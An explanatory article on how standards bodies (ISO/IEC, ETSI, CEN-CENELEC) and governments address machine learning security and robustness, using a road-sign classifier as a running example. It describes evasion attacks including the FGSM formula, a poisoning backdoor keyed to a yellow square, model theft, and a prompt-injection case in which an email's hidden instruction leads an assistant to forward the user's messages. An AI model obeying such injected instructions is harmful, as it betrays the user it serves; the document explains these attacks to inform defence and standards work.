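# Machine learning security and robustness in technical standards and in public policy

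## How standards work, and what security and robustness mean for machine learning

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. To make a program that recognises road signs, developers collect photographs, label each one with the right answer, and let a training procedure adjust the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. Such programs can fail when their inputs change, and people can attack them through their data, inputs and outputs. Robustness is a system's ability to maintain its performance when inputs or conditions change, by chance or by design. Machine learning security means protecting a learning system from people who try to change its behaviour, steal it or extract its data.

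Since the late 2010s, standards bodies and governments have both addressed these risks. A standards body is an organisation that drafts and publishes technical standards by an agreed procedure. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) do this worldwide, and CEN, CENELEC and ETSI do it for Europe. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance on the same subjects, but it is a government agency and does not need national members to vote on its documents. Comparing these bodies with legislators and ministries means asking who acted when, what form their action took, and how well technical experts and policymakers understand each other.

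### How a committee makes a standard

A technical standard is a published document of requirements or guidance, voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. *Standards at a glance*, a British introduction from the AI Standards Hub, says that standards go through proposal, drafting, comment and voting, approval, publication and review, whichever body develops them. ISO and IEC set out their stages in a shared rulebook. The current edition took effect on 5 October 2026, as ISO (2026) had announced in a letter to its committees that May. AI standards published before then were developed under earlier rules with much the same stages.

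A proposal can come from a national standards body, such as BSI in Britain or ANSI in the United States, from another committee, or from certain outside organisations. Under the rules of ISO/IEC (2026), the participating members of the relevant committee then vote on it, normally over 12 weeks. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least four of them (five in a committee with 17 or more participating members) must also promise to provide experts to do the work.

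A working group of these experts writes the draft. National members appoint most of them, but the experts act in a personal capacity rather than on behalf of their country. Once the group agrees on a text, the committee circulates it for comment for at least eight weeks. The committee must respond to every comment and keeps revising the draft until the chair judges that there is consensus. Consensus means general agreement, with no sustained opposition on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. An objector who holds out has a right to a hearing and can appeal, but cannot veto the draft.

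The draft then goes to the enquiry, a 12-week vote open to every national body, including those that took no part in the committee. Two-thirds of the votes from participating members must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. The second threshold can be harder to meet. If 30 participating members vote and nobody else does, 20 votes in favour meet the first threshold, but the 10 against are a third of the total and the draft fails. A draft that passes and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. If it passes but needs technical changes, the national bodies usually vote once more, over six weeks and by the same thresholds, on a final text whose technical content is fixed.

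These ballots and comment periods add up to 38 weeks at their default lengths, not counting drafting time. A project that has not reached the final approval stage after 36 months lapses automatically unless the committee obtains an extension of up to a year.

After publication, the committee has to review the document before a "stability date", which for a first edition is at most five years away. From May 2027, stability dates replace ISO's older system of periodic reviews. The committee can confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the document, and a confirmation can hold for up to 12 years. It can start a revision sooner, but the revision has to go through drafting and voting again. The quicker procedure for corrections covers only mistakes, not outdated information. This is slow for a subject in which attack methods change quickly. The AI Standards Hub expects that AI standards will need updating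 more often than the customary every five years.

CEN and CENELEC follow a similar process but place stronger obligations on their members. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards*, national bodies suspend their own work on a topic once a European project on it begins. During the public enquiry, anyone with an interest may comment on the draft, and the national bodies then cast weighted votes. After publication, every member country must adopt the text as a national standard and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it. Under the plan in CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process*, the procedure will become shorter from early 2027, when a draft that passes the enquiry will go directly to publication unless the committee makes technical changes. CEN and CENELEC can also adopt ISO and IEC standards as European ones.

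According to ISO, the working groups consist mostly of practitioners from the relevant field, and consumers are represented through Consumers International and national committees. More than three-quarters of ISO's members come from developing countries, but low-income countries participate much less than high-income ones. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025), low-income countries participate in 7% of ISO's active technical committees and high-income countries in 84%. Advanced economies send on average 525 delegates a year to ISO meetings, and low-income countries send nine. Companies also have an incentive to attend, because a firm that steers a standard in its direction gains an advantage over competitors. A multinational can join several national bodies, each of which has a vote.

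### Standards, specifications and technical reports

ISO and IEC publish several kinds of document, some of which contain no requirements. The table lists the main kinds and their ISO/IEC voting rules.

| Document | Content | Vote needed to publish |
|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Requirements, recommendations or both | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
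| Technical Specification | May set requirements, on a subject still under development | Two-thirds of participating members' votes |
| Publicly Available Specification | May set requirements, for an urgent market need; lasts six years at most | Simple majority of participating members' votes |
| Technical Report | Information only | Simple majority of participating members' votes |

ISO explains that survey data, experimental results and accounts of the state of the art usually go in a technical report. A technical report cannot contain recommendations. If a committee cannot settle the technical issues in time for a full standard, it can publish a technical specification first and convert it into a standard later.

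In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Suppose a standard for road-sign classifiers contained the sentence "The developer shall test the system on partly covered signs and record the error rate." An auditor could check whether the developer had done so. If the sentence used "should" instead, a developer could skip the test and still claim to follow the standard. A technical report could only describe such tests and what researchers have found with them. An International Standard may also consist entirely of guidance, so the label "International Standard" does not guarantee that a document contains requirements.

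### How standards enter policy

The World Bank observes that most standards are voluntary and exist because private parties want them. A company may follow one to improve its product or to reassure customers. Buyers also write standards into contracts, which legally obliges the seller to meet them even when no legislation requires it.

Governments can produce the same effect by citing a standard. A ministry buying traffic cameras may require bidders to conform to a named standard, and a parliament may write that requirement into law for everyone. The World Bank distinguishes laws that cite one dated edition from laws that cite whatever edition is the latest. If a law cites a dated edition, the legal duty does not change when the committee revises the standard, and legislators have to amend the law to adopt the revision. Citing the latest edition keeps the law current but lets a committee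 change what the law requires.

In the European Union, by contrast, legislators write the aim into the law and leave the detail to harmonised standards. These are European standards that CEN, CENELEC or ETSI writes at the European Commission's request and that the Commission cites in the EU's Official Journal. The legal basis is Regulation 1025/2012, in which the European Union (2012) also called for the appropriate involvement of public authorities and small firms in standardisation.

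A company that follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who would have to show that the product falls short. The standard is voluntary, but a company that uses another method has to demonstrate that its product satisfies the law. Commission officials observe the committee's meetings but do not draft the standard. They review the published standard against the law, and the presumption begins only once the standard is cited in the Official Journal.

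The EU AI Act relies on this arrangement for high-risk AI systems, the categories of system subject to its main safety and security duties, so the type of document has legal consequences. According to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, documents that contain only guidance and recommendations cannot provide a presumption of conformity. A technical report on attacks may therefore be very useful to a developer without giving any legal protection.

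### What can go wrong with a road-sign classifier

A car might have a camera and a classifier that assigns each image a label, such as "stop" or "speed limit 80", and a score for how strongly the image fits that label. The classifier relies only on statistical patterns learned from training photographs, not on a rule written by an engineer that a stop sign is a red octagon. These patterns may include incidental features of the photographs, such as good weather or the typical height of a signpost.

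The most ordinary problem is natural change in the input, with no attacker involved. Snow covers half the sign, low sun bleaches the image, the paint fades, or the car crosses into a country where the signs look different. The image no longer resembles the training photographs, and the label may be wrong. Some error is normal even in good conditions. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, explains this through precision and recall. Precision is the share of the classifier's "stop" labels that are right, and recall is the share of real stop signs that it finds. If the developers let the classifier apply the "stop" label on weaker evidence, it will miss fewer signs but raise more false alarms. Machine learning systems do not reach 100% on both, and it is hard to predict when one will fail.

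An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly and deliberately so that a model gets it wrong. Standards texts often call this evasion. On a digital image the alteration can be a faint change to many pixels, and on a real sign it can be a few stickers that pass for graffiti. It works because training fixes the boundary between "stop" and "speed limit" only roughly, where there were examples to go by. An image that looks like a perfectly plain stop sign to a person can lie close to that boundary in some direction, and the attacker searches for the direction. (How small an alteration must be to count as slight is a mathematical question, and people who want to measure robustness have to answer it.)

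How worried the carmaker should be depends on the threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they know, what they can do and what they want. An attacker with a full copy of the classifier can calculate an effective alteration. One who can only submit images and see the labels has to use trial and error, and a teenager with stickers may have neither kind of access. A claim that a classifier resists attack means little unless it specifies which of these attackers the classifier resists.

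Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change what a model learns, so the attacker acts before the car is on the road. Someone who can add pictures to the training data might include stop signs with a small yellow square in one corner and label them "speed limit 80". The finished classifier could then recognise ordinary stop signs, pass its tests, and fail only where the attacker has stuck a yellow square. Checking every photograph by hand would prevent this, but Bezombes and colleagues point out that the quantity of data can make that impossible. They also mention accidental mislabelling, such as a dog labelled "wolf", which does similar damage. The Joint Research Centre lists model poisoning as a separate threat, in which the attacker tampers with the model itself, for example a ready-made one that the carmaker downloads and builds on.

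Other attacks copy the classifier or reveal information about its training data, and the car may still read signs perfectly while they happen. In model theft, a competitor copies the trained model's file, or submits many images to the model and trains an imitation on its outputs. In training data extraction, an attacker uses the model's outputs to work out what was in the training photographs, or whether a particular photograph was among them. This matters if the photographs show faces or number plates.

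Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have a weakness that the road-sign classifier lacks. They receive both their instructions and the material they work on as text, with no dependable barrier between the two. An attacker can exploit this by placing instructions inside the material, which is called prompt injection. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise an email in which the sender has hidden a request to forward the user's other messages, and the assistant may carry it out. The attacker does not need to distort the text subtly or have access to the model. The possible harm grows with the system's permissions, so an assistant that can send mail or run programs can do more damage than one that only writes summaries.

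### Safety, security and robustness

A system is safe to the extent that it does not injure people or cause other unacceptable damage. Security concerns protection against an adversary, and robustness concerns performance under change. A single event can be a failure of all three. Suppose somebody puts stickers on a stop sign so that a car's classifier reads it as a speed limit, and the car does not brake and hits a cyclist. Robustness failed because the classifier lost its performance when the input changed, security failed because the protections did not prevent a deliberate attack, and safety failed because the cyclist was injured.

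Small changes to the example show that robustness, safety and security can fail separately. If mud covers the sign, robustness and safety fail, but security is not involved because there is no attacker. If the stickers make the classifier misread the sign but the car stops in time because it also has a map showing the junction, robustness and security fail but safety holds. Theft of the model is a failure of security alone. If the classifier reads the sign correctly but the brakes then fail, the car is unsafe for reasons unrelated to machine learning.

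Institutions define security and robustness differently. Bezombes and colleagues describe a narrow meaning of AI cybersecurity, which is protecting a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability against attack, and a broad one that adds robustness, accuracy, data quality, human oversight and other features. The Joint Research Centre, following the AI Act, separates robustness from cybersecurity. It associates robustness with errors, faults and inconsistencies in the surroundings, and places poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality under cybersecurity. Machine learning researchers, however, commonly use "adversarial robustness" when they study evasion. The same evasion attack can therefore fall to different committees, depending on which definitions apply. CEN and CENELEC have one joint committee for cybersecurity and data protection and another for artificial intelligence,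 and Bezombes and colleagues saw a risk that AI and cybersecurity specialists would deal with overlapping matters separately. The Joint Research Centre asked the drafters to coordinate the two sets of standards closely and have them refer to each other.

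## What the international standards bodies have published

In 2017, ISO and IEC set up SC 42, a subcommittee for artificial intelligence, under their joint committee for information technology. ANSI runs the subcommittee's secretariat. In May 2020, SC 42 published ISO/IEC TR 24028, a 43-page technical report on what makes an AI system trustworthy. ISO/IEC (2020) defined trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. The report covers topics ranging from bias, opacity and privacy to hardware faults, with two pages on data poisoning, adversarial attacks and model theft. It excludes levels of trustworthiness from its scope, so it describes data poisoning without specifying how much resistance to it is enough.

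The report's definitions also come from different families of standards. "Safety" comes from a guide for writers of safety standards and means freedom from risk that is not tolerable. "Security" comes from a model of software quality and means that people and programs get only the access to data that they are authorised to have. The report lists adversarial attacks among its security threats, but putting stickers on a stop sign hardly fits this definition because the attacker gains no access to data. The defined terms include "robot" and "robotics" but not "robustness".

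### The 24029 series on robustness

Ten months later, SC 42 defined robustness in another technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1. By its definition, a robust system keeps performing equally well "under any circumstances" (ISO/IEC, 2021). No system can do that, and the procedure in the report starts by replacing the general aim with specific goals. One bad goal, according to the report, is that a network must be robust to inputs unlike those in its training data. The same network could meet this goal completely or not at all, depending on which inputs the tester picks. Once the testers have a usable goal and a way to measure it, they plan and run the tests, interpret the results and decide whether the system is robust enough. If it is not, they return to whichever earlier step needs correcting.

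The report sorts tests into statistical, formal and empirical methods. With a statistical method, a tester measures performance on a set of data and compares it with a target. For the road-sign classifier, the tester could measure accuracy on 5,000 clear photographs and then on the same photographs with artificial fog. A formal method proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined region, including untested ones. Empirical methods rely on trials and expert judgement, such as driving the car through a town while engineers assess how it behaves. Other engineers might judge the same drive differently, so ISO/IEC advised combining empirical methods with statistical ones.

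ISO/IEC acknowledged that tests are unlikely to cover enough inputs to guarantee performance, and that proofs usually need approximations because the networks and their inputs are so large. It also said that errors on adversarial examples are inherent in deep neural networks and that the known remedies are only partly effective.

A certifier needs more than a technical report, because certification means confirming that a product meets requirements and a technical report sets none. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) came out a week after TR 24029-1. Its authors, from the certification company TÜV Austria and the Johannes Kepler University in Linz, wrote that machine learning still lacked well-established standards. They drew up their own audit catalogue instead, restricted to low-risk systems trained on labelled examples.

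The second part of the series, ISO/IEC 24029-2, is a full International Standard on formal methods. SC 42 prepared it with the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC. National bodies voted on the draft between July and October 2022, and ISO and IEC published the standard in August 2023.

The case for formal methods is that there are too many possible inputs for testers to try more than a sample. ISO/IEC (2023) noted that a colour image of *n* pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each value, can take at most 256³ⁿ forms. Even for an image of 32 by 32 pixels, that number has about 7,400 digits.

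A formal method has three steps. The analyst writes the network as a mathematical function *f*, which takes pixel values and returns a label. Next comes the requirement. Let *x* be one photograph of a stop sign and R(*x*) the set of all images that result from rotating it by up to five degrees. The requirement could be that

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ in R(*x*),

which means that no rotation of up to five degrees changes the label. Finally, a program tries to prove the statement. It may find a proof, or a counterexample (a particular rotation that changes the label), or it may end without a result. An inconclusive result can come from the approximations. To save computation, some programs work out a set of outputs that is certain to include all the real ones but may include others. If a wrong label turns up in that larger set, the program cannot tell whether any real image would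 produce it.

This example is a local property because it concerns only images close to one photograph, so a proof for one stop sign does not cover the next. A global property holds for all valid inputs. Analysts can write one for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, whose inputs are meaningful quantities with known ranges. Writing one for a camera is much harder, because a single pixel value means nothing by itself and nobody can list the values that make up a valid street scene. ISO/IEC acknowledged that formal methods can be hard to apply to large systems and that their use on neural networks was still fairly new.

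The requirements in Part 2 concern how to carry out the analysis. The user "shall" use clearly defined attributes to describe the domain, which is the set of inputs the network is meant to handle. To prove that a network keeps performing when its inputs are noisy, the user "shall" state a stability property, which expresses how far the output stays the same as the input varies. Part 2 only recommends, with a "should", that the training data represent the data in use. A developer could follow all of this correctly and still find that the classifier is stable only for rotations of up to half a degree.

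Part 3 covers statistical methods. Work on it began in August 2023, according to *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3*, a project record from DIN, the German standards body. The enquiry draft is dated 8 December 2025. In June 2026, the ISO/IEC catalogue listed the enquiry vote as closed and the document as still a draft.

The draft imposes many more duties than Part 2 and spreads them over the life of the system. ISO/IEC (2025) requires an organisation to identify and document robustness risks, define the intended domain, set thresholds before testing and justify them. The organisation must test disturbances separately where possible and in meaningful combinations, such as fog at dusk. Once the system is in use, it must collect fresh data and repeat the assessment against the same thresholds, at intervals that depend on the risk.

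The simplest of the methods measures a drop in performance. If P₀ is the performance under expected conditions, P₁ the performance under disturbed ones and *t* the threshold, the system counts as robust when

P₀ − P₁ < *t*.

Suppose the road-sign classifier labels 97% of clear photographs correctly and 91% of foggy ones, a drop of six percentage points. A manufacturer with a threshold of eight points would pass it, and one with a threshold of five would fail it. Both can conform to the draft if they chose their thresholds in advance and justified them by the system's use and good practice in the field. Road-sign classifiers and music recommenders can therefore have different thresholds, but a buyer would learn little from the phrase "robust according to ISO/IEC 24029-3" without knowing the threshold.

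Other methods measure the share of tests that a system fails, or estimate the probability that a disturbance somewhere in the domain will break a stated property. The second approach uses sampling techniques designed to find rare failures. It can produce counterexamples but, unlike a formal proof, cannot guarantee that the property holds. The draft also describes methods that estimate the smallest disturbance that could change the network's decision, or how sharply its outputs curve as the inputs vary. ISO/IEC recommended using these estimates only to compare models, since they do not show that a model is robust enough.

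Deliberate attacks get little space. The draft treats adversarial robustness as one kind of robustness within the intended domain, and the clause on measuring it is two sentences long. It suggests fixing a maximum size for the alteration and computing the share of altered inputs that the network gets wrong. Among the techniques it names for making the alterations is the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which calculates for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would increase the network's error, and then shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

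*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓL),

where L is the network's error on the image and ∇ₓL is the rate at which the error changes with each pixel. Another technique, Projected Gradient Descent, takes many smaller steps of this kind and stays within the same limit. It usually finds more errors, so a developer who uses only the faster technique will usually report a better score for the same network. The clause does not set ε, choose between the techniques or describe the attacker.

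### ETSI's work on attacks

In October 2019, ETSI started an Industry Specification Group on securing AI, a type of group that works alongside ETSI's permanent committees. ETSI's *Liaison statement* (2019), a notice to the Internet Engineering Task Force, said the group aimed to protect AI systems from attack, counter attacks that use AI, and use AI for defence. The group's chair, Alex Leadbeater, explained the need for it in Land Mobile's *AI security group publishes first findings*, saying that there was plenty of discussion about AI ethics but none about standards for securing AI.

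The group planned to model its first document on an earlier ETSI problem statement about the security of virtualised telephone networks, which Converge Digest described as highly influential. ETSI published the new document, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement*, in December 2020. It divides the life of a machine learning system into eight stages, from collecting data to upgrading the finished model, and considers confidentiality (who can see information), integrity (whether data and results are accurate) and availability (whether the system works when people need it) at each stage. ETSI identifies problems of all three kinds in training and deployment, but none specific to machine learning in model design and software build, which it considers to need only ordinary software security.

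The problem statement also makes distinctions that help describe an attack precisely. It distinguishes attackers by whether they know all, some or none of a system's internal workings. It also separates poisoning, which requires action only during training, from a backdoor, which requires the attacker to plant a pattern during training and use it later. By this definition, the yellow square that makes a classifier misread stop signs is a backdoor planted through poisoning.

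Some of the boundaries are less clear. ETSI put adversarial examples under availability when they appear in testing, on the grounds that a model that fails on them does not deliver its service, and put attacks on the inputs of a running system mainly under integrity. It discussed a chatbot from 2016, which internet trolls manipulated into posting offensive messages within hours, under bias rather than security. ETSI also admitted that researchers had proposed plenty of theoretical attacks while practical attacks with real motivation and impact were less common. In 2020 the case for the work therefore rested mostly on laboratory results. (NIST later published a taxonomy of its own for such attacks.)

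Reports on particular parts of the problem followed. In May 2021 ETSI (2021) announced a report on mitigation, which reviews defences against the threats in the problem statement and their limitations. According to Security World Market's *New report sets a base line on strategy for securing AI*, the mitigation report concentrates on deep learning, the family of methods behind image and speech recognition. The July 2024 version, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024), is still intended as a technical survey. A report on data supply chain security came out in August 2021. Leadbeater had mentioned work on testing when the problem statement appeared, and ETSI's technical report on security testing is dated July 2024.

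In October 2023 ETSI decided to replace the industry group with a full technical committee. ETSI (2023) explained that industry groups may not work on standardisation requests from the European Commission, and it wanted to be able to respond to one for the AI Act. The committee first met that December and, according to ETSI (2023), adopted 11 work items. In *A view from ETSI TC SAI*, presented at a workshop during Poland's presidency of the EU Council, the committee's chair, Cadzow (2025), said that the Commission had not invited ETSI to work on the AI Act request.

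The change did affect the kinds of document ETSI produced. According to ETSI (2025), the industry group's problem statement and its reports on mitigation and data supply became technical reports, while its classification of threats and its report on explaining AI decisions became technical specifications, which can set requirements. In January 2026 the committee's work led to ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard with baseline security requirements. By July 2026 ETSI's web page for the committee, *TC SAI*, also listed security requirements for the computing platforms that run AI and a common format for reporting AI incidents.

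### ISO/IEC 27090 on security threats

ISO and IEC assigned AI security to SC 27, their information security subcommittee, rather than SC 42. Its working group on security controls began work on ISO/IEC 27090 in 2022. Germany's public enquiry on the draft ran until 9 July 2025, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090* (2025). ISO27001security's *AI security standard at FDIS* reported that the text was a final draft by February 2026. ISO and IEC published the standard in October 2026. BSI's catalogue entry for the British edition is *BS ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026).

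According to ISO27001security, a website that follows ISO's information security standards, ISO/IEC 27090 covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, including data and model poisoning, evasion, model theft and attempts to find out what was in the training data. It spends about a page on each, explaining the attack, its possible effects on an organisation, and how to detect and mitigate it. Annexes match the attacks to stages in a system's life and discuss federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data.

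ISO27001security notes that the standard mainly covers deliberate attacks by capable outsiders and largely disregards design flaws, bugs, power failures and insiders. The standard is written from the perspective of the organisation that owns the AI system, so it does not deal with criminals who use AI against other people. ISO27001security also finds it odd that the standard emphasises detecting attacks so heavily, since general security measures can stop an attack that nobody has noticed.

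ISO/IEC 27090 is an International Standard that consists of guidance. The 2025 draft had "guidance" in its title and the published edition does not, but ISO's summary still describes it as guidance. Because it consists of guidance, the standard cannot by itself provide a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC have been preparing a separate European standard, prEN 18282, for that purpose.

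### Functional safety

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, such as a car's electronics applying the brakes when they should. Industry had standards for it long before machine learning became common. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 mentions one from the car industry, ISO 26262, which requires manufacturers to justify how they design, build and test embedded software. That is difficult for a trained classifier, because engineers cannot point to the lines of code that define a stop sign.

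ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024, addresses this difficulty for industry in general. It covers AI inside a safety function, such as a classifier that triggers emergency braking, conventional safety functions that guard equipment under AI control, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The second is the easiest to justify by established methods. For example, if a simple mechanical limiter stops a robot arm from reaching a worker, an engineer can check the limiter without understanding the neural network that moves the arm.

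ISO's road vehicle committee published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors or random hardware faults. As a Publicly Available Specification, it can set requirements. SC 42 has also planned a successor to TR 5469, ISO/IEC TS 22440. A 2024 list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, includes it as an approved project with "Requirements" in its title.

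### Surveys, guidance and requirements

| Subject | Surveys and problem statements | Guidance | Documents that set requirements or may do so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | TR 24028 (2020), TR 24029-1 (2021) | None in the series | 24029-2 (2023), 24029-3 (draft) |
| Security | ETSI problem statement (2020) and mitigation report (2021) | 27090 (2026) | ETSI EN 304 223 (2026) |
| Functional safety | TR 5469 (2024) | None in the series | PAS 8800 (2024), TS 22440 (planned) |

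All three subjects began with documents that only inform, and work on requirements came later. For robustness, ISO and IEC went straight from a survey to a standard with requirements in under two and a half years. That standard covered the most mathematical and least scalable of the three groups of methods. The standard for statistical methods, which ISO and IEC called the most common, was still in draft five years after the survey. In security, however, ETSI published requirements nine months before ISO and IEC published guidance.

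Part of the explanation is that a requirement, unlike a survey, needs agreement about what everyone should do as well as about what exists, and the research was unsettled. ISO/IEC described the assessment of neural networks as an open area of research in 2021, and formal methods for them as an active field of investigation in 2023. The requirements that the committee did agree on are mostly about procedure, because members can agree that developers must choose and justify a threshold even if they can't agree on the number.

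### How the committees divided the work

The committees largely divide the work along older specialisms, which puts each subject with people who know it. ISO/IEC treats robustness as part of reliability, which is part of software quality, and SC 42's working group on trustworthiness took it up. SC 27 already wrote the standards on information security, so it was the natural place for work on attacks on AI. Functional safety has its own engineers, methods and certifiers, and carmakers were used to working through the road vehicle committee. ETSI's committee crossed these boundaries more freely. While still an industry group, it declared that AI has to be safe as well as secure (ETSI, 2023), and by 2025 Cadzow listed a proposed report on functional safety.

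Other organisations have worked on some of the same topics. The IEEE, an engineers' association whose standards do not go through national bodies, published IEEE 3129 in 2023, on testing the robustness of image recognition services. It overlaps with the 24029 series, but it concerns one type of application and includes adversarial attacks. In December 2019, ETSI described its plans to the security study group of ITU-T, the United Nations body for telecommunications standards, in *LS/i on Securing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In a talk at an ITU workshop on generative AI, ETSI (2024) reported that it had also written to CEN and CENELEC's AI committee, ENISA and the Joint Research Centre to seek collaboration. Such letters help committees avoid duplicating work, but they do not oblige anyone to fill gaps in the standards.

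Evasion is the clearest example of a subject that belongs to several committees. SC 27 explains how to detect and mitigate it, and SC 42 explains how to measure it in a two-sentence clause of 24029-3. A carmaker also needs to know whether the remaining risk to a cyclist is tolerable. Functional safety engineers commonly answer such questions with probabilities of failure. They can use a rate such as one hardware fault in a hundred million hours because those faults occur at random. But an attacker who can test altered signs beforehand will choose one that fools the classifier, so even if only 1% of alterations do, the relevant probability may be close to 100%. Engineers therefore cannot simply carry over the clause in 24029-3, or any robustness threshold, into a safety calculation.

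Accidental errors in training data are also hard to place among these standards. ETSI's problem statement covers careless data collection alongside deliberate poisoning, while ISO/IEC 27090 concentrates on deliberate poisoning. SC 42 has a separate series on data quality, ISO/IEC 5259, and the draft of 24029-3 refers readers to it. A developer who finds mislabelled stop signs may not know whether somebody mislabelled them on purpose, and so may not know which document applies.

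### Language models and agents

Most of these documents describe systems that produce a label or a number. TR 24028 and ETSI's problem statement came out before chatbots were widely used, although ETSI listed fake conversation as an example of misuse. ISO/IEC 24029-2 defines the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and uses text as an example of a domain. There are infinitely many valid English sentences, so the standard suggests describing the domain by a property with a limit, such as maximum sentence length. That makes a mathematical statement possible, but scale remains a problem for proofs about large language models.

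The draft of 24029-3 has more on language. It describes tests that swap neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, or add a random web address to the end of a message, and check whether the output changes. These tests work well for a program that labels reviews as positive or negative, but less well for a chatbot, whose wording can change while its answer stays correct. The draft lets users specify how much change is acceptable, but for measures of language performance it refers to a standard that was also still in preparation.

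The draft uses "agent" in an older sense, to mean a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them. It describes how to test sequences of actions to estimate whether an agent could reach an undesirable state, such as a robot leaving its permitted area. ISO/IEC recommended statistical methods for this only where the range of possible outputs is small enough. A robot with four possible moves may meet that condition, but an agent built on a language model chooses each word, or piece of a word, from tens of thousands of candidates. With 50,000 candidates, a message 100 pieces long has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible forms.

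The security standard ISO/IEC 27090 covers prompt injection and output injection, in which a model's output carries an attack into another program. Both matter for agents, which read material from strangers and pass their results to other software. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 does not mention prompt injection, and its methods, which alter an existing input, would not easily capture it. A hidden instruction in an email can be ordinary text that the model reads correctly but should not follow. ETSI's recent work on generative AI is mostly about harm to other people. Its report covers deepfakes, spam, disinformation and malicious code, as well as false statements by models. ETSI also planned a report applying the principles of EN 304 223 to generative systems.

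## When governments took up the same risks

A common view of AI policy is that technical bodies lead and legislators lag. In *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI*, a review for the British government, Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues wrote that academics worried about machine learning security first, industry followed, and regulators took notice only recently, after generative AI appeared. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) described a growing concern that governance is not keeping pace with the technology. They noted that OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5, while some US laws with AI provisions took up to 664 days from proposal to enactment.

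Legislators may be slower than AI companies, but they are not always slower than standards committees. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU published it as law in July 2024, three years and three months later. SC 27 started work on ISO/IEC 27090 in 2022, and the standard came out in October 2026, so it took at least six months longer than the Act. The comparison is a little unfair to the standard, because the Act leaves technical detail to the standards bodies.

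### The policy texts

The US government described attacks on machine learning as early as October 2016, in the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*. The plan came from NITRD, the programme through which US federal agencies coordinate their computing research. NITRD named "adversarial machine learning" as a key research area and listed three ways to compromise a system: contaminating its training data, modifying its algorithms, and subtly changing an object so that the system fails to identify it, such as with a prosthetic that fools facial recognition. NITRD also wrote that AI in critical systems must cope with accidents as well as intentional attacks, which is close to later standards' distinction between robustness and security.

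NITRD took its material directly from researchers, and the plan's references on AI safety include *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research paper from the same year as the plan. The slides in SoS-VO's *An Overview of Administration Activities in Artificial Intelligence* show that the plan also contained a strategy on standards and benchmarks. A government was therefore calling for AI standards before ISO and IEC set up SC 42, the main international committee on AI standards, in 2017. But the plan only guided research funding and imposed no duties on companies that built or sold AI systems.

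European policymakers followed in April 2019 with guidelines from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel appointed by the European Commission. According to the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the group had released a draft in December 2018 that received more than 500 comments. Under the guidelines, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust, and one of the more detailed requirements is "technical robustness and safety". PANELFIT, a project on data protection in research, lists the four parts of this requirement: resilience to attack and security, a fallback plan and general safety, accuracy, and reliability and reproducibility.

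For the road-sign classifier, resilience would mean that stickers do not easily fool it. A fallback plan might have the car slow down and alert the driver when the camera cannot read a sign. Accuracy is the share of signs the classifier labels correctly, and reproducibility means it behaves the same way when engineers repeat a test under the same conditions.

The expert group added a pilot checklist of questions for developers. Ethics Guides' *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI* reproduces the group's warning that completing the list is not evidence of legal compliance. A question on the list might lead a developer to consider stickers on signs, but the developer would still have to decide how many misread signs are acceptable.

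The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, adopted its Recommendation on AI in May 2019. Under its *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, AI systems should function appropriately throughout their lives, in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions, without posing unreasonable safety or security risks. For example, mud on a stop sign is an adverse condition, and stickers are a foreseeable misuse. The principle is more realistic than ISO/IEC's 2021 definition of robustness, which covered "any circumstances", but it does not specify which risks are unreasonable. According to the OECD, leaders of the G20, which includes non-OECD countries such as China and India, welcomed principles drawn from the Recommendation in June 2019.

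In 2021, the European Commission turned these aims into draft law when it proposed the AI Act. It sorted AI systems by risk and proposed, in what became Article 15, that high-risk systems should have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Parliament and the Council of member states later added a chapter on general-purpose models, which include large language models, according to the Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online timeline last updated in October 2026.

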